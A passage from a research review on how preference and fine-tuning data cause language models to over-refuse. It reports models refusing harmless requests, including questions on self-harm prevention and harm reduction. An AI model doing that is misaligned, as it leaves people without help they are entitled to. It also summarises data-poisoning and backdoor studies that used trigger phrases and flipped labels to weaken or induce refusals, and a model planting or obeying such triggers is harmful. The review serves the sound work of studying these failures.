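The labels depend on which model assigns the attributes. Replacing Llama with GLM-4.5-Air reversed 46 of the 465 labels, and replacing it with Mistral-Large reversed 40. These numbers are not far below the 65 reversals whose effect the study measured.

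The rules also contain value choices. Applied literally, they could treat a question about how to support a friend who self-harms as a request for a method on a sensitive topic. A refusal would then rank above a useful answer. The study acknowledges that the rules cannot distinguish harmful instructions from a safe alternative.

The training results come from one model and a small, selected set of pairs. A phrase matcher counted refusals from the first 400 characters of each response, and nobody assessed whether the answers were helpful or harmful. Still, the study is unusually good evidence that labels alone can change over-refusal. The reversals came from ordinary choices about how to run a labelling process, not from deliberate label flips like those in data-poisoning experiments.

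### Labelling helpfulness and safety separately

With a single label, annotators must weigh a helpful but dangerous answer against a safe but useless one. Developers can avoid this by collecting separate labels for helpfulness and safety, and Meta went further with Llama 2 by training two reward models. *SafeDPO* (Kim, Kim and colleagues, 2026) compares two methods that use separate labels. Both train on PKU-SafeRLHF-30K, which has labels for which response is more helpful, which is safer, and whether each is safe.

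Safe RLHF, a method from 2023, trains one model to score helpfulness and another to score harm. Reinforcement learning then trains the language model to be as helpful as possible while keeping its average harm score below a limit the developer sets. Because the limit applies to the average, some unsafe responses can remain.

SafeDPO has no such allowance. Its ideal model gives every unsafe response a probability of zero and chooses among the safe ones by helpfulness. It approaches this by editing the preference pairs before training:

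| More helpful response | Other response | Change to the pair |
|---|---|---|
| Safe | Safe or unsafe | None |
| Unsafe | Safe | Reverse the label |
| Unsafe | Unsafe | Remove the pair |

Training then uses the DPO loss with one addition:

$$L=-\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\log\sigma\big(\hat{s}(x_i,c_i)-\hat{s}(x_i,r_i)-\Delta\,[h(r_i)-h(c_i)]\big)$$

Here $h$ is 1 for an unsafe response and 0 for a safe one. When a safe response beats an unsafe one, the margin $\Delta$ makes the loss larger until the gap between their scores has grown by $\Delta$. Kim and colleagues prove that the margin does not change the ideal model. This fits the theory section, since a safe response wins every such comparison and the ideal gap is already infinite. In practice the margin does affect training, and a very large one made the model less helpful.

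The table shows results on XSTest. Over-refusal includes partial refusals, and all the models learned from the same dataset.

| Training method | Over-refusal on safe prompts | Harmless responses to unsafe prompts |
|---|---|---|
| DPO on helpfulness labels | 0% | 14.5% |
| The same, without pairs where an unsafe response wins | 0.4% | 26.5% |
| DPO on harmlessness labels | 4% | 81.5% |
| Safe RLHF | 3.2% | 84.5% |
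| SafeDPO | 12.4% | 100% |

Removing the pairs in which an unsafe response was preferred helped only a little. Swapping the labels when the other response was safe, as SafeDPO does, helped far more, presumably because the model then learned from pairs that ranked the safe response above the unsafe one.

Separate labels for helpfulness and safety resolve the conflict that comes from mixed instructions. An annotator can label an answer both more helpful and unsafe, and the developer decides explicitly which judgement takes priority. If a refusal and an answer to a harmless question are both safe, the helpfulness label should favour the answer, so data that include such pairs still discourage needless refusals.

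Model judges can fail to separate helpfulness from safety. GPT-4 rated SafeDPO's responses as the most helpful, but human raters gave the often unsafe SFT model a helpfulness score of 0.87 and gave SafeDPO and Safe RLHF about 0.50 each. Kim and colleagues suspect that GPT-4 counted safety as part of helpfulness. The human raters also found the two safety methods almost equally safe and helpful, so their ratings did not reflect the difference in over-refusal on XSTest.

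Disagreement about borderline requests also remains, in the safety label. Suppose ten annotators all find an explanation of lock-picking more helpful than a refusal, but six of them call it unsafe. If the developer takes a majority vote, SafeDPO reverses the pair and trains the model to refuse. If two of the six change their minds, it trains the model to answer. In both cases, the four annotators in the minority have no influence.

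The choice between the methods also depends on how one weighs unnecessary refusals against harmful responses. Compared with the Safe RLHF model, the SafeDPO model fully or partly refused 23 more of XSTest's 250 safe prompts and gave 31 fewer harmful responses to the benchmark's 200 unsafe prompts.

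## What data-poisoning studies show about small shares of data

In a data-poisoning study, researchers change training examples on purpose to find out what an attacker could do, whereas the label reversals in the relabelling study were not deliberate. Data-poisoning studies also provide evidence of how sensitive a model is to its data, because the researchers know how many examples they changed and what behaviour they intended to produce. Most of these studies tie the change to a marker in the prompt, such as a fixed phrase, and compare the model's responses with and without it.

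### PoisonBench

*POISONBENCH* (Fu, Sharma and colleagues, 2025) made the widest comparison. It used DPO to train 22 models with 0.5 to 32 billion parameters on two kinds of altered data. In the first, 3% of the pairs in HH-RLHF favoured responses that mentioned a particular company or political subject. In the second, 5% of the pairs in UltraFeedback, a general preference dataset, favoured the response that was worse in one respect, such as helpfulness or honesty. Both shares follow an earlier study, *Best-of-Venom*.

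On marked prompts, mentions rose by an average of 0.7 percentage points in the least affected model and 82 in the most affected. In the second task, helpfulness scores fell by 21 to 58 points, but honesty scores never fell by more than 12 points. On unmarked prompts, most models stayed within about 2 points of a model trained on unaltered data.

Larger models were not consistently safer. The table covers the six families that the study tested at more than one size, with results averaged over the four subjects or qualities.

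| Family | Parameters (billions) | Rise in mentions (points) | Fall in quality score (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2.5 | 0.5, 1.5, 3, 7, 14, 32 | 8, 29, 16, 31, 78, 54 | 16, 23, 27, 28, 31, 33 |
| Qwen-1.5 | 4, 14 | 37, 82 | 24, 29 |
| Llama-2 | 7, 13 | 67, 12 | 20, 24 |
| OLMo | 1, 7 | 10, 15 | 13, 17 |
| Gemma-2 | 2, 9 | 11, 9 | 20, 25 |
| Yi-1.5 | 6, 9 | 2, 1 | 24, 27 |

The first task shows no clear trend. In the second, the larger models' scores fell more in every family, perhaps because they started higher.

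Fu and colleagues also varied the share of altered pairs from 0.01% to 5% in three models. The logarithm of the mention rate rose roughly in a straight line with the share. For mentions of the carmaker Tesla by Llama-3-8B, the fitted line is

$$\log f = 143.37\,r - 7.41$$

where $f$ is the fraction of responses with a mention and $r$ is the share of altered pairs. This gives a mention rate of 0.06% with no altered pairs, 0.25% at a share of 1%, 4.5% at 3% and 79% at 5%. Fu and colleagues conclude that even a minimal amount of altered data can change a model substantially. But on this line the first 1% does very little, and the effect becomes large only after several more.

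The fit is also rough. For Qwen-1.5-14B, the corresponding line gives a mention rate of 6.5% at a share of 3%, but the rise in the main results at that share is 65 points. At a share of 5%, the line gives a rate of 140%, which is impossible.

Neither main task measures refusal. The closest result comes from a smaller experiment with Llama-2-7B, in which the altered pairs favoured the less harmless response. The harmlessness score on marked prompts fell by 22.7 points with DPO and by 15.9 with IPO, which, according to the theory section, should amplify labels less than DPO. On unmarked prompts, the score changed by less than 2 points with either method.

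### Why a small share can be enough

In the theory section, the ideal refusal rate depended on the labels for prompts that the model treats alike, not on the whole dataset. A few labels can therefore have a large effect if they make up most of the labels for one such group of prompts.

Suppose 10,000 pairs each compare a refusal with an answer, and 30% favour the refusal. One topic accounts for 300 of the pairs and has the same split, so 210 of its pairs favour the answer. Reversing those 210 labels changes 2.1% of the data, but every pair on the topic now favours refusal. An ideal DPO model that recognises the topic would refuse every request about it.

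Now suppose the same number of reversals is scattered over all the pairs in which the answer is preferred, and the model doesn't distinguish between topics. The refusal is then preferred in 32.1% of the pairs instead of 30%. With $\beta=0.1$ and a starting refusal rate of 10%, the ideal refusal rate after training rises from 0.002% to 0.006%, a change no ordinary test would detect.

The same arithmetic explains why average scores look normal in poisoning studies. If 3% of a test's prompts concern the affected topic, refusing all of them raises the overall refusal rate by about 3 points, and if none do, the rate does not change.

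Altering preference pairs can also affect a model's responses to markers that never appeared in training. In another test, Fu and colleagues altered 3% of the pairs. Llama-3-8B's helpfulness score was about 63 with the ordinary markers and 27 with the altered ones. It was 28 and 32 with two related markers that were absent from the training data.

### Data that weaken refusal

Pathmanathan, Chakraborty and colleagues (2025), in *Is Poisoning a Real Threat to LLM Alignment?*, reversed the labels of some pairs in the harmlessness part of HH-RLHF and trained three models of about 7 billion parameters with DPO. They chose either random pairs or those with the most influence on training. The table shows GPT-4's average harmfulness rating, from 1 to 5, for Llama-2-7B's responses to marked prompts after five passes over the data.

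| Labels reversed | Random pairs | Influential pairs |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 2.30 | 2.28 |
| 0.5% | 2.26 | 3.42 |
| 1% | 2.20 | 3.46 |
| 4% | 3.43 | 4.24 |
| 5% | 2.93 | 4.32 |

Reversing 0.5% of the labels, about 212 pairs, had as much effect as reversing 4% at random. The results for random reversal are noisy, since reversing 5% had less effect than reversing 4%. Longer training and a lower $\beta$ both strengthened the effect, which fits the formula in the theory section.

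Label reversals with no marker had a much weaker effect. In Mistral-7B, reversing 25% of the labels, all on influential pairs, had about the same effect as reversing 50% at random. Random reversals tied to a marker had more effect than reversals of influential pairs without one. The influential pairs also differed between models. Mistral and Gemma shared 22% of their most influential 0.5% of pairs, and Llama 2 shared almost none with either, so ordinary labelling mistakes are unlikely to fall mainly on the pairs that most influence a given model.

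The effect of poisoned data also depends on the stage of training. In *Sequential Data Poisoning in LLM Post-Training*, Sanderson, Wang and colleagues (2026) altered the SFT data, the preference data or both, and measured how often the final model complied with harmful requests that carried a marker. Altering 2% of the refusals in the SFT data produced over 90% compliance immediately after SFT, but normal DPO or reinforcement learning then reduced compliance to close to zero.

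The effect of the preference data depended heavily on how the researchers used them. With DPO, reversing 1.5% of the labels made Qwen3-1.7B comply with 93% of the marked requests, and reversing 2% made it comply with all of them. When the researchers used the pairs to train a reward model instead, reversing 5% had almost no effect on the final model. This is probably because reinforcement learning can strengthen only responses that the model sometimes writes, and a model that has learned to refuse rarely writes harmful ones. When Sanderson and colleagues also altered the SFT data, the same reward-model data made their larger models comply. Testing only one training stage can therefore miss weaknesses that appear when the data for both stages are altered.

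### Data that make a model refuse harmless topics

Al Mamun, Alouani and Abu-Ghazaleh (2025), in *Poison Once, Refuse Forever*, studied the opposite change. They used SFT on 10,000 examples, including refusals of harmless questions about one subject, such as a political party, or from one group of people, such as lawyers. When these refusals made up 12% of the data, four models refused 88–91% of test questions about the chosen subjects and about 2% of other harmless questions. The models' general helpfulness and safety scores stayed close to those of models without the added refusals.

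Smaller shares also had large effects. When 2% of the data was poisoned, Llama-2-7B refused 68% of questions about the targeted subjects. When the refusals covered only one kind of question about a subject, such as a party's healthcare policy, 0.2% of the data, or about 20 examples, produced a refusal rate of 73%. But training made 100 passes over the data, and a developer who makes two or three might need a much larger share for the same result.

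Later training weakened the refusals without removing them. After 150 passes over 1,000 unrelated examples about cricket, the model still refused 19–27% of questions about the chosen subjects. Refusals that made up 1% of a medical chatbot's earlier training data led it to refuse 23% of questions from patients of one ethnic group, even after further training on 10,000 exchanges between doctors and patients. The chatbot rarely refused the same questions from other patients.

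A model's over-refusal score can improve even as the model becomes useless on one topic. In *Adversarial Benchmarks and BenchDoor Attacks*, Wu, Hong and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned two small base models on 12,000 general examples and 1,300 harmless prompts on sensitive subjects. Most of the 1,300 prompts had helpful answers, but 266, or 2% of all the training data, asked about preventing self-harm or reducing the harm from drug use and were answered with refusals. The first two columns of figures show the share of acceptable responses to *FalseReject*'s harmless prompts on other topics. "General data only" means a training set of the same size without the sensitive prompts.

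| Model | Acceptable, general data only | Acceptable, with the added data | Refusals on the two topics, with the added data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | 53.0% | 90.3% | 91.7% |
| Gemma-3-4B | 50.2% | 86.6% | 99.7% |

A developer who looked only at the benchmark would have adopted these data. The models trained on general data already did poorly on about half of the harmless prompts, so they probably refused some questions on the two topics too. The added refusals may therefore not account for all of the last column. Each figure also comes from a single training run. Still, the two kinds of topic differ greatly, and people who ask about self-harm or overdoses may badly need an answer.

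Unusual training loss does not reliably identify such refusals. When Al Mamun and colleagues removed the half of the training examples with the highest loss, they removed only 48% of the added refusals, no better than chance. In Wu and colleagues' test, the added refusals had lower loss than other examples after two passes through the training data. Al Mamun and colleagues suggest that refusals are easy to learn because the original model can already refuse. If so, the same kind of filter would also miss refusals that a developer included by accident.

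### Preferences that models learn but seldom show

Wu and colleagues also tried altering preference pairs, which had a weaker effect. They changed 10% of the pairs in an HH-RLHF training set so that, on prompts about AI, the preferred response criticized AI and the rejected one was similar but without the criticism. They then trained two models with DPO. The second and third columns show how often each model gave the critical response a higher probability than the rejected one on the altered training pairs.

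| Model | Before DPO | After DPO | Critical responses to new prompts about AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-2.8B | 6.5% | 98.7% | 30% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1.3% | 99.6% | 7% |

Before DPO, each model had criticised AI in 1% of its responses to the new prompts. Wu and colleagues argue that DPO trains only the comparison between two responses, so a model can favour the chosen response over the rejected one and still be very unlikely to produce it. Another possibility is that the models learned the particular training pairs rather than the general pattern. Testing the models on new pairs that express the same preference would help to distinguish these explanations.

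The result is hard to reconcile with Sanderson and colleagues' finding that reversing 2% of the labels produced complete compliance. A model can probably learn to respond to a fixed phrase more easily than to a topic, and it may learn to comply with a request more easily than to volunteer an opinion. The studies also used different models and training settings. In either case, accuracy on the training pairs can't replace counting refusals in the responses a model writes.

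### How many labels a broad change requires

Some theoretical results seem to suggest that preference data are harder to poison. *Efficient Preference Poisoning Attack on Offline RLHF* (Yang, Xu and Lai, 2026) cites a 2025 analysis by Nika and colleagues in which the number of pairs an attacker must add to an existing dataset grows in proportion to the dataset's size.

Yang and colleagues derive a bound for reversed labels. They study log-linear models, in which a response's score is a weighted sum of fixed features. Reversing one label then shifts the gradient of the DPO loss by a fixed amount, whose length is at most $2\beta$. To make training settle on a particular target model, these shifts must together cancel the pull of the original data away from it. The number of reversals $K$ must therefore satisfy

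$$K\ge\frac{\lVert g\rVert}{2\beta}$$

where $g$ is the gradient of the original loss at the target model, summed over all pairs. If the pairs' contributions average out to a gradient of length $0.1\beta$ per pair, an attacker has to reverse at least 5% of the labels, however large the dataset is. This is a minimum, and the real number may be much higher.

These results are compatible with the experiments. A number that grows in proportion to the dataset can still be a small share of it, such as 1%. The bound is also low when the target model differs from the original only on prompts that the original data hardly cover, such as those with an unusual marker, because few existing pairs conflict with the change. A general change in how often a model refuses would conflict with many pairs and so require many more reversals.

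### Random and deliberate label errors

*Robust Direct Preference Optimization Under Preference Label-Flip Attacks* (Yang, Xu and Lai, 2026), by the same three researchers, directly compares random and deliberate reversals. They reversed 30% of the labels in 160,000 pairs from Stanford Human Preferences, a dataset built from Reddit. The table shows how far the trained model was from one trained on the original labels, measured by KL divergence, which is zero when two models assign the same probabilities. "Trimming" removes the 30% of pairs whose reversal could shift the gradient most.

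| Labels reversed | Ordinary DPO | DPO corrected for random errors | DPO with trimming |
|---|---|---|---|
| At random | 0.041 | 0.010 | 0.039 |
| On the pairs that trimming would remove | 0.155 | 0.304 | 0.018 |
| To reach a particular target model | 0.289 | 1.079 | 0.335 |

With ordinary DPO, the targeted reversals moved the model seven times as far as the same number of random ones. The correction for random errors worked well on random errors but made the effects of both deliberate attacks worse. Trimming was the best remedy when the attack fell on the pairs it removed, but it was slightly worse than doing nothing against the targeted attack. A developer therefore needs some idea of where label errors come from before choosing a remedy.

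Defences can also make results worse when few labels are wrong. In a smaller test on HH-RLHF, with 5% of the labels reversed by the targeted attack, ordinary DPO ended 0.015 from the original model, while versions with an added penalty for moving away from the starting model ended 0.039 away. The defence therefore did more damage than the attack. All these experiments used small log-linear models on fixed text features. The order of the results may carry over to language models, but the sizes of the effects probably will not.

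### What this implies for accidental imbalance

Accidental imbalance differs from poisoning because nobody chooses the examples for their effect, and the examples are often spread over many kinds of prompt. In the closest tests, labels were reversed at random with no marker, and the effect was small for the number of labels changed. Independent mistakes in 1% or 2% of a developer's labels are unlikely to change refusal rates much.

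But accidental patterns in the data can also be concentrated in one topic. A developer's only prompts about drugs might come from a project in which workers tried to provoke harmful answers. Nearly every pair that mentions drugs would then favour a refusal, though such pairs might make up less than 1% of the data. The training loss does not depend on anyone's intentions, so the model could learn to refuse harmless questions about drugs much as it would from poisoned data. Ordinary disagreement between annotators would weaken the effect, because some labels would favour answering.

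The shares in these studies are therefore not thresholds for a safe dataset. A share of 0.2% was enough with perfectly consistent refusals, a narrow subject and 100 passes over the data, while 10% produced only a modest change in one DPO experiment. The studies also don't show how often accidental concentrations occur in real preference data, where a small random sample could easily miss them.

The poisoning studies mostly cover the extreme case in which every altered label favours the same kind of response. An experiment closer to the accidental case would use a natural topic and no marker. Researchers could fix the number of pairs on that topic and vary the share that favours refusal, for example from 50% to 100%, then measure refusals of harmless and harmful requests on that topic and related ones.

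## What model developers report about their own data mixes

Developers train larger models on more preference data than most academic groups can, so their reports show how the data mix affects refusal in realistic conditions. But most of them describe how a developer fixed a problem, and only a few include a controlled comparison.

### Why Anthropic's 2022 assistant became evasive

Early in the work that produced HH-RLHF, Bai and colleagues found that many of their models gave the same exaggerated replies to anything remotely sensitive. If a user expressed any displeasure, the models recommended therapy or professional help.

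"Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback" attributes its models' excessive caution to the way harmlessness comparisons were collected. Each conversation continued from the response that the worker had picked as more harmful. This let workers explore how badly a model could behave, but it made conversations worse as they went on. After the first turn, the data rarely included a good response to a harmful request, such as explaining why the request is harmful and trying to talk the user out of it. The models therefore learned what to avoid but not what to do instead.

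In such data, "I can't answer that" is enough to beat most alternatives. To use this reply, a model only has to recognise harmful requests, which is easier than learning to be helpful. During reinforcement learning, the model's harmlessness scores climbed to the top of the range found in the comparison data, while its helpfulness scores stayed well inside their range. Bai and colleagues concluded that training had gone too far on harmlessness and not far enough on helpfulness.

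They partly fixed the problem by using a larger share of helpfulness prompts in reinforcement learning. This changed which requests the model was trained on but did not add better replies to the harmlessness comparisons. They report neither the new share nor refusal rates before and after the change, so the size of the effect is unknown.

In a more controlled test of reward models from the same paper, Bai and colleagues kept the total at 42,000 comparisons and varied the helpfulness share from 0% to 100% in steps of 10%. Reward models trained on only one kind of data did much worse than chance on the other, and larger models were less sensitive to the proportions. In a related test, giving the harmlessness data ten times as much weight in the loss reduced accuracy on helpfulness comparisons by 7.4% in a model with 13 million parameters but by only 1.5% in one with 52 billion. This fits the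 SmolLM2 results in the section on conflicting labels, where interference also shrank with model size. However, a reward model can rank the pairs in its dataset well and still give stock refusals a high score, so these accuracies are weak evidence of how evasive the final assistant would be.

In *Constitutional AI*, Bai, Kadavath and colleagues (2022) acknowledged that the workers had rewarded evasive replies to harmful requests. They wanted the new assistant to still decline such requests, but to engage with the user and explain its objections. If a user asks for help hacking into a neighbour's wifi, for example, the assistant should call this an invasion of privacy and advise against it.

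Anthropic had a helpful model criticise and rewrite its own answers to harmful prompts according to a short list of written principles, then used the rewritten answers for supervised fine-tuning. A model then replaced human workers in choosing the better of two responses to harmful prompts, while people still provided the helpfulness labels.

Crowdworkers judged the resulting models less harmful, at a given level of helpfulness, than models trained on human labels for both helpfulness and harmlessness. But these crowdworkers were told to prefer the less evasive of two equally harmless responses, which favoured the new models. The method also changed the SFT data, the label source and the target response together, so the improvement can't be credited to the new target alone.

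### More safety data in Llama 2

Meta ran a more direct test of data composition while developing Llama 2 in 2023. It trained versions of the model on the same set of about 900,000 helpfulness examples, adding 0%, 1%, 10%, 25%, 50% or 100% of a set of about 100,000 safety examples, so safety data never exceeded about 10% of the mix. As the amount of safety data increased, the average score from Meta's safety reward model rose on adversarial prompts, and the least safe responses gradually disappeared. The average helpfulness score stayed about the same.

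False refusals rose mainly on borderline prompts, which are harmless but contain alarming words, such as a request for a "Christmas crack" recipe. On a set of 210 such prompts, the false-refusal rate rose from 15% to 27%, or by about 25 prompts. On ordinary helpfulness prompts, it rose from 0.006% to 0.05%, or from one refusal to eight, so a developer who tested only those prompts would have noticed almost no increase.

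Meta also published responses to a few prompts, along with each response's reward-model scores. The prompts included a request for "hilariously spicy" jokes for a comedy roast and a question about what "sex in a pan", a dessert, tastes like. Each cell lists the safety score, then the helpfulness score.

| Safety data used | Comedy roast | Dessert |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.05, 0.65 | 0.47, 0.18 |
| 10% | 0.18, 0.66 | 0.73, 0.14 |
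| 25% | 0.91, 0.48 | 0.83, 0.11 |
| 50% | 0.94, 0.41 | 0.89, 0.09 |
| 100% | 0.93, 0.38 | 0.92, 0.07 |

The model trained on all the safety data answered the dessert question by warning against sexual activity with a pan, and this response got the highest safety score of the five. A safety score can therefore rise because a model has become needlessly cautious. The examples are hand-picked, but they show why Meta needed a separate measure of false refusals.

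Adding all the safety data enlarged the dataset by only about a ninth, so longer training is unlikely to explain the results. The kind of data Meta added is less clear, because it describes the experiment as part of RLHF but refers to the training recipe for SFT. The result may therefore be further evidence about SFT rather than about preference pairs.

### Two reward models

Meta trained separate reward models for helpfulness and safety because it suspected that the tension between the two goals would make it hard for a single model to score both well. It still trained each model on both kinds of data. The safety model's mix was 90% safety data, including Anthropic's harmlessness comparisons, and 10% helpfulness data. Meta found this 10% especially useful for pairs in which both responses were safe, where a helpful answer can rank above a needless refusal.

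| Reward model | Accuracy on Meta's safety pairs | Accuracy on Meta's helpfulness pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Safety | 64.5% | 56.2% |
| Helpfulness | 62.8% | 63.2% |

The safety model was less than 2 points better than the helpfulness model on safety pairs but 7 points worse on helpfulness pairs. Using the safety model alone would have lost a lot of information about which answers people found useful.

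Annotators also recorded whether each response in a safety pair was safe. Both responses were safe in 47% of the pairs and unsafe in 35%. Only the remaining 18% compared a safe response with an unsafe one, and the safe response was preferred in all of them because Meta left out pairs in which annotators preferred the unsafe one. Meta does not report how many of the safe responses were refusals.

### Borderline prompts and model size in Llama 3

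For Llama 3, Meta added borderline prompts to the training data. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) describes these as prompts that resemble adversarial ones but that the model should answer helpfully. In one example from Meta's tests, a user asks how to "steal the spotlight" from a friend. Meta used borderline prompts in both SFT and DPO, and included a higher proportion of them in the more difficult risk areas.

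One figure plots how often models trained on different balances of safety and helpfulness data broke Meta's safety policy and how often they refused harmless prompts. The 8-billion-parameter model needed a larger proportion of safety data than the 70-billion-parameter model to be about as safe, and it had a worse trade-off between the two errors. Meta attributes this to the larger model being better at telling adversarial prompts from borderline ones. This matches the prediction in the theory section.

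Meta therefore chose different mixes for different model sizes, but it does not publish the ratios. The figure shows the effect of varying the balance between safety data and helpfulness data, so it does not isolate the effect of borderline prompts. For DPO, Meta reports that it ran multiple experiments to find the best ratio of adversarial, borderline and helpfulness examples, but it does not give the results.

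Meta also found that DPO worked particularly well when the two responses in a pair had very different ("nearly orthogonal") internal representations. This is consistent with Razin and colleagues' finding that pairs of similar responses can make a model refuse less. Because the two results come from different models and methods, the similarity of paired responses is worth checking in any preference dataset.

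The data mix is only one cause of the refusals users see. When Meta used a separate model, Llama Guard 3, to filter requests to and responses from the largest Llama 3 model, policy violations in English fell by 86% and false refusals rose by 102%.

### Missing rejected refusals at OpenAI

The clearest case of a small imbalance with a large effect comes from OpenAI's *Rule Based Rewards for Language Model Safety* (Mu, Helyar and colleagues, 2024). The paper describes a model that refused every harmless prompt in the evaluation, although safety data made up only 1% of the comparisons used to train its reward model.

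Annotators rated four responses to each safety-related prompt. The training prompts included 2,679 that the model should firmly refuse and 2,679 that it should answer. Many of the prompts it should answer were borderline, such as requests to classify harmful text. Only a third of them came with a low-rated refusal, so the data contained about three good refusals for every bad one. As a result, the reward model gave needless refusals almost the same score as helpful answers.

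To correct this, the researchers took each prompt the model should answer and replaced one of its weaker responses with a refusal from a list of about 50. The next model no longer refused everything. This strongly supports the theory section's claim that the outcome depends on how refusals rank against answers on similar prompts, not on their share of the whole dataset. But OpenAI made only one before-and-after comparison, and its short list of refusals may have made bad refusals unusually easy for the reward model to recognise.

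The model was still overcautious after the correction. The next table compares it with a model trained only on helpfulness data and one trained using Rule-Based Rewards, OpenAI's new method. Researchers on the team judged the responses without knowing which model wrote them.

| Source of safety training | Responses without disallowed content | Harmless prompts answered |
|---|---|---|
| None | 93.6% | 98.1% |
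| Human comparisons, corrected | 100% | 84.7% |
| Rule-Based Rewards | 97.3% | 97.0% |

Of the 283 harmless prompts in this test, 198 came from XSTest. The model trained on human comparisons answered 95.5% of these, according to an automatic measure. The other 85 came from real conversations that a moderation model had flagged. If the human judges agreed with the automatic measure on the XSTest prompts, the model must have refused about 40% of the other 85, and a test using only XSTest would have missed most of its refusals.

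Rule-Based Rewards avoid the need for human safety comparisons. The researchers divide a written policy into simple statements about a response, such as that it refuses or that it is judgmental. A language model then estimates the probability that each statement is true, and these estimates adjust the score during reinforcement learning:

$$R(x,y)=s(x,y)+\sum_j w_j\,\phi_j(x,y)$$

Here $s$ is the score from a reward model trained only on helpfulness, $\phi_j$ is usually the estimated probability that statement $j$ is true, and $w_j$ is its weight. The researchers fit the weights so that ideal responses outrank poor ones in a set of machine-written examples. If the model refuses a harmless prompt during training, the rules lower its reward directly, even if no one collected a comparison containing such a refusal. People still had to label 518 responses, which the researchers used to improve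 the grading model's instructions.

Correcting the reward in this way does not remove the need to balance the prompts. When Mu and colleagues changed the ratio of prompts the model should refuse to prompts it should answer in reinforcement learning, any gain in safety came with more over-refusal. Using more of the safety prompts also made the model safer and slightly increased over-refusal.

### Rewarding safe help instead of refusal

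OpenAI later changed what it rewards. Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues (2025), in *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions*, argue that training a model to classify requests as acceptable or unacceptable makes it too dependent on wording. For example, OpenAI's o3 fully answered a technical question about igniting a firework compound from a distance, but refused it when the wording sounded more suspicious.

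Their method, which OpenAI used for GPT-5, judges the response instead. In SFT, the model learns to choose between a full answer, a limited answer without dangerous detail, and a refusal that offers alternatives. In reinforcement learning, each response to a safety-related prompt earns the reward

$$r=h\cdot s$$

where $h$ is its helpfulness and $s$ its safety, both between 0 and 1. Suppose a full answer has a helpfulness of 1, a general overview 0.6 and a bare refusal 0.1. If the full answer is dangerous ($s=0$) and the others are safe ($s=1$), the overview earns the most. If all three are safe, the full answer does. A bare refusal does not win in either case, whereas in Anthropic's 2022 harmlessness data it was often enough. Helpfulness also includes useful alternatives and clear explanations, so a good refusal can earn a high reward when no safe answer exists.

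OpenAI trained two models similar to its o4-mini, one to refuse and the other to use safe completion. They had the same architecture, amount of safety training and other post-training data. On about 9,000 safety-related prompts from ChatGPT users, the safe-completion model was safer when the user's intent was unclear and about equally safe otherwise. Its safe responses were slightly more helpful on harmless and unclear prompts. On malicious prompts, their helpfulness was more than a point higher on a four-point scale.

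Human reviewers, who did not see OpenAI's policy, compared responses to 2,000 prompts about illicit behaviour. They rated 90% of the safe-completion model's responses safe, compared with 87% of the other model's. They found the safe-completion model's response more helpful in 53% of comparisons and the other model's in 30%.

This comparison is unusually well matched for a developer's report, but it does not measure how many harmless prompts each model refused. Helpfulness rose most on malicious prompts, and much of that gain probably reflects better refusals. The scale gives a bare refusal 1 point and a response with safety education 2, even if neither does what the user asked. The helpfulness averages also exclude unsafe responses, so they cover somewhat different sets of responses for the two models.

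Anthropic appears to have moved in a similar direction. Yuan and colleagues note that in its February 2025 report on Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Anthropic described preferring responses that both follow policy and are more helpful.

### Recent open models

Some developers of open models publish more detail, but they often have less capacity to test different mixes, so outsiders can see which mix was used but not how others would have performed. In the Olmo 3 project, Ettinger and colleagues found that reinforcement learning took too much time and computing power to test every combination of datasets. They tried datasets separately for the first 500 to 1,000 steps and tested the overall mix only occasionally. They then reused the 7-billion-parameter model's mix for the 32-billion-parameter model because they lacked the resources to develop another. If Meta's finding about model size holds for Olmo,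 this mix may not be the best one for the larger model.

*Manacá-1B-Instruct-2* (2026), a report on a small Brazilian Portuguese model, describes a mistake in its SFT data. Its developers increased the number of harmful prompts from 50 to 465 and generated 1,539 refusals from them, but did not add any general examples. The share of general examples fell from about 49% to 10.6%, and over-refusal nearly doubled. Either the added refusals or the smaller share of general examples could have caused the increase. The developers' tests between versions were also very small, with only 34 prompts for over-refusal.

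They then ran a scan to isolate the effect of the general share. Six training runs used the same 1,539 refusals and 280 helpful answers to harmless requests, with enough general data added to make up 10%, 20%, and so on up to 60% of the mix. This design holds more constant than most, but raising the general share from 10% to 60% also enlarges the dataset from about 2,000 examples to about 4,500, so the scan combines the effect of proportion with that of additional training. The ratio of refusals to helpful answers stays at 5.5 to 1 throughout, although the theory suggests that this ratio could matter more if the harmless requests resemble the harmful ones.

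*How I Aligned Your Model* (2026) describes multilingual safety training for several open models, including Apertus-8B. It lists the size of each training dataset and its weight in the SFT mix, and it tests the models after each stage. It finds that general instruction tuning lowers the success rate of attacks but also makes models refuse more harmless prompts. These tests show at which stage over-refusal appears, but not which part of the data causes it.

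All the DPO pairs for that project came from the fine-tuned Apertus model. Razin and colleagues saw refusals fall after training on such pairs, so it is as important for developers to disclose how they generate the responses as how many pairs they use.

### What developers no longer publish

The major developers' accounts differ in how much they disclose:

| Account | Amounts of safety data disclosed | Comparison of mixes |
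|---|---|---|
| Bai and colleagues, 2022 | Comparisons of each kind, by round of collection | Reward models, in steps of 10% |
| Meta on Llama 2, 2023 | Approximate totals | Six amounts of safety data |
| *The Llama 3 Herd of Models*, 2024 | No ratios | Mixes at two model sizes, shown only as a plot |
| Mu and colleagues, 2024 | Numbers of prompts and shares of the data | Ratios of prompts in reinforcement learning |
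| Yuan and colleagues, 2025 | The same amount for both models, but no figure | Two training methods |

Meta reported approximate amounts of safety data for Llama 2, but for Llama 3 it showed results without the data ratios that produced them. OpenAI gave detailed figures for the research models in its 2024 paper, but its account of the method used for GPT-5 describes the reward and omits the number and balance of the prompts. Only Mu and colleagues come close to reporting how often refusals are preferred and rejected on similar prompts.

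Without these figures, outsiders cannot repeat the experiments or check whether another feature of the data explains the results. Many of the tests are also private. Meta acknowledges that outsiders cannot reproduce its Llama 3 safety results, so it does not name the competing models.

Developers also choose which results to publish. Anthropic's evasive assistant and OpenAI's model that refused everything both appear in papers that propose a remedy. Failed attempts that led to no remedy, and mixes that made no difference, are less likely to be published. These reports are therefore good evidence that imbalances can cause over-refusal in large models, but poor evidence of how often this happens or how reliably a given correction works.

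## What dataset audits have found and what an audit should check

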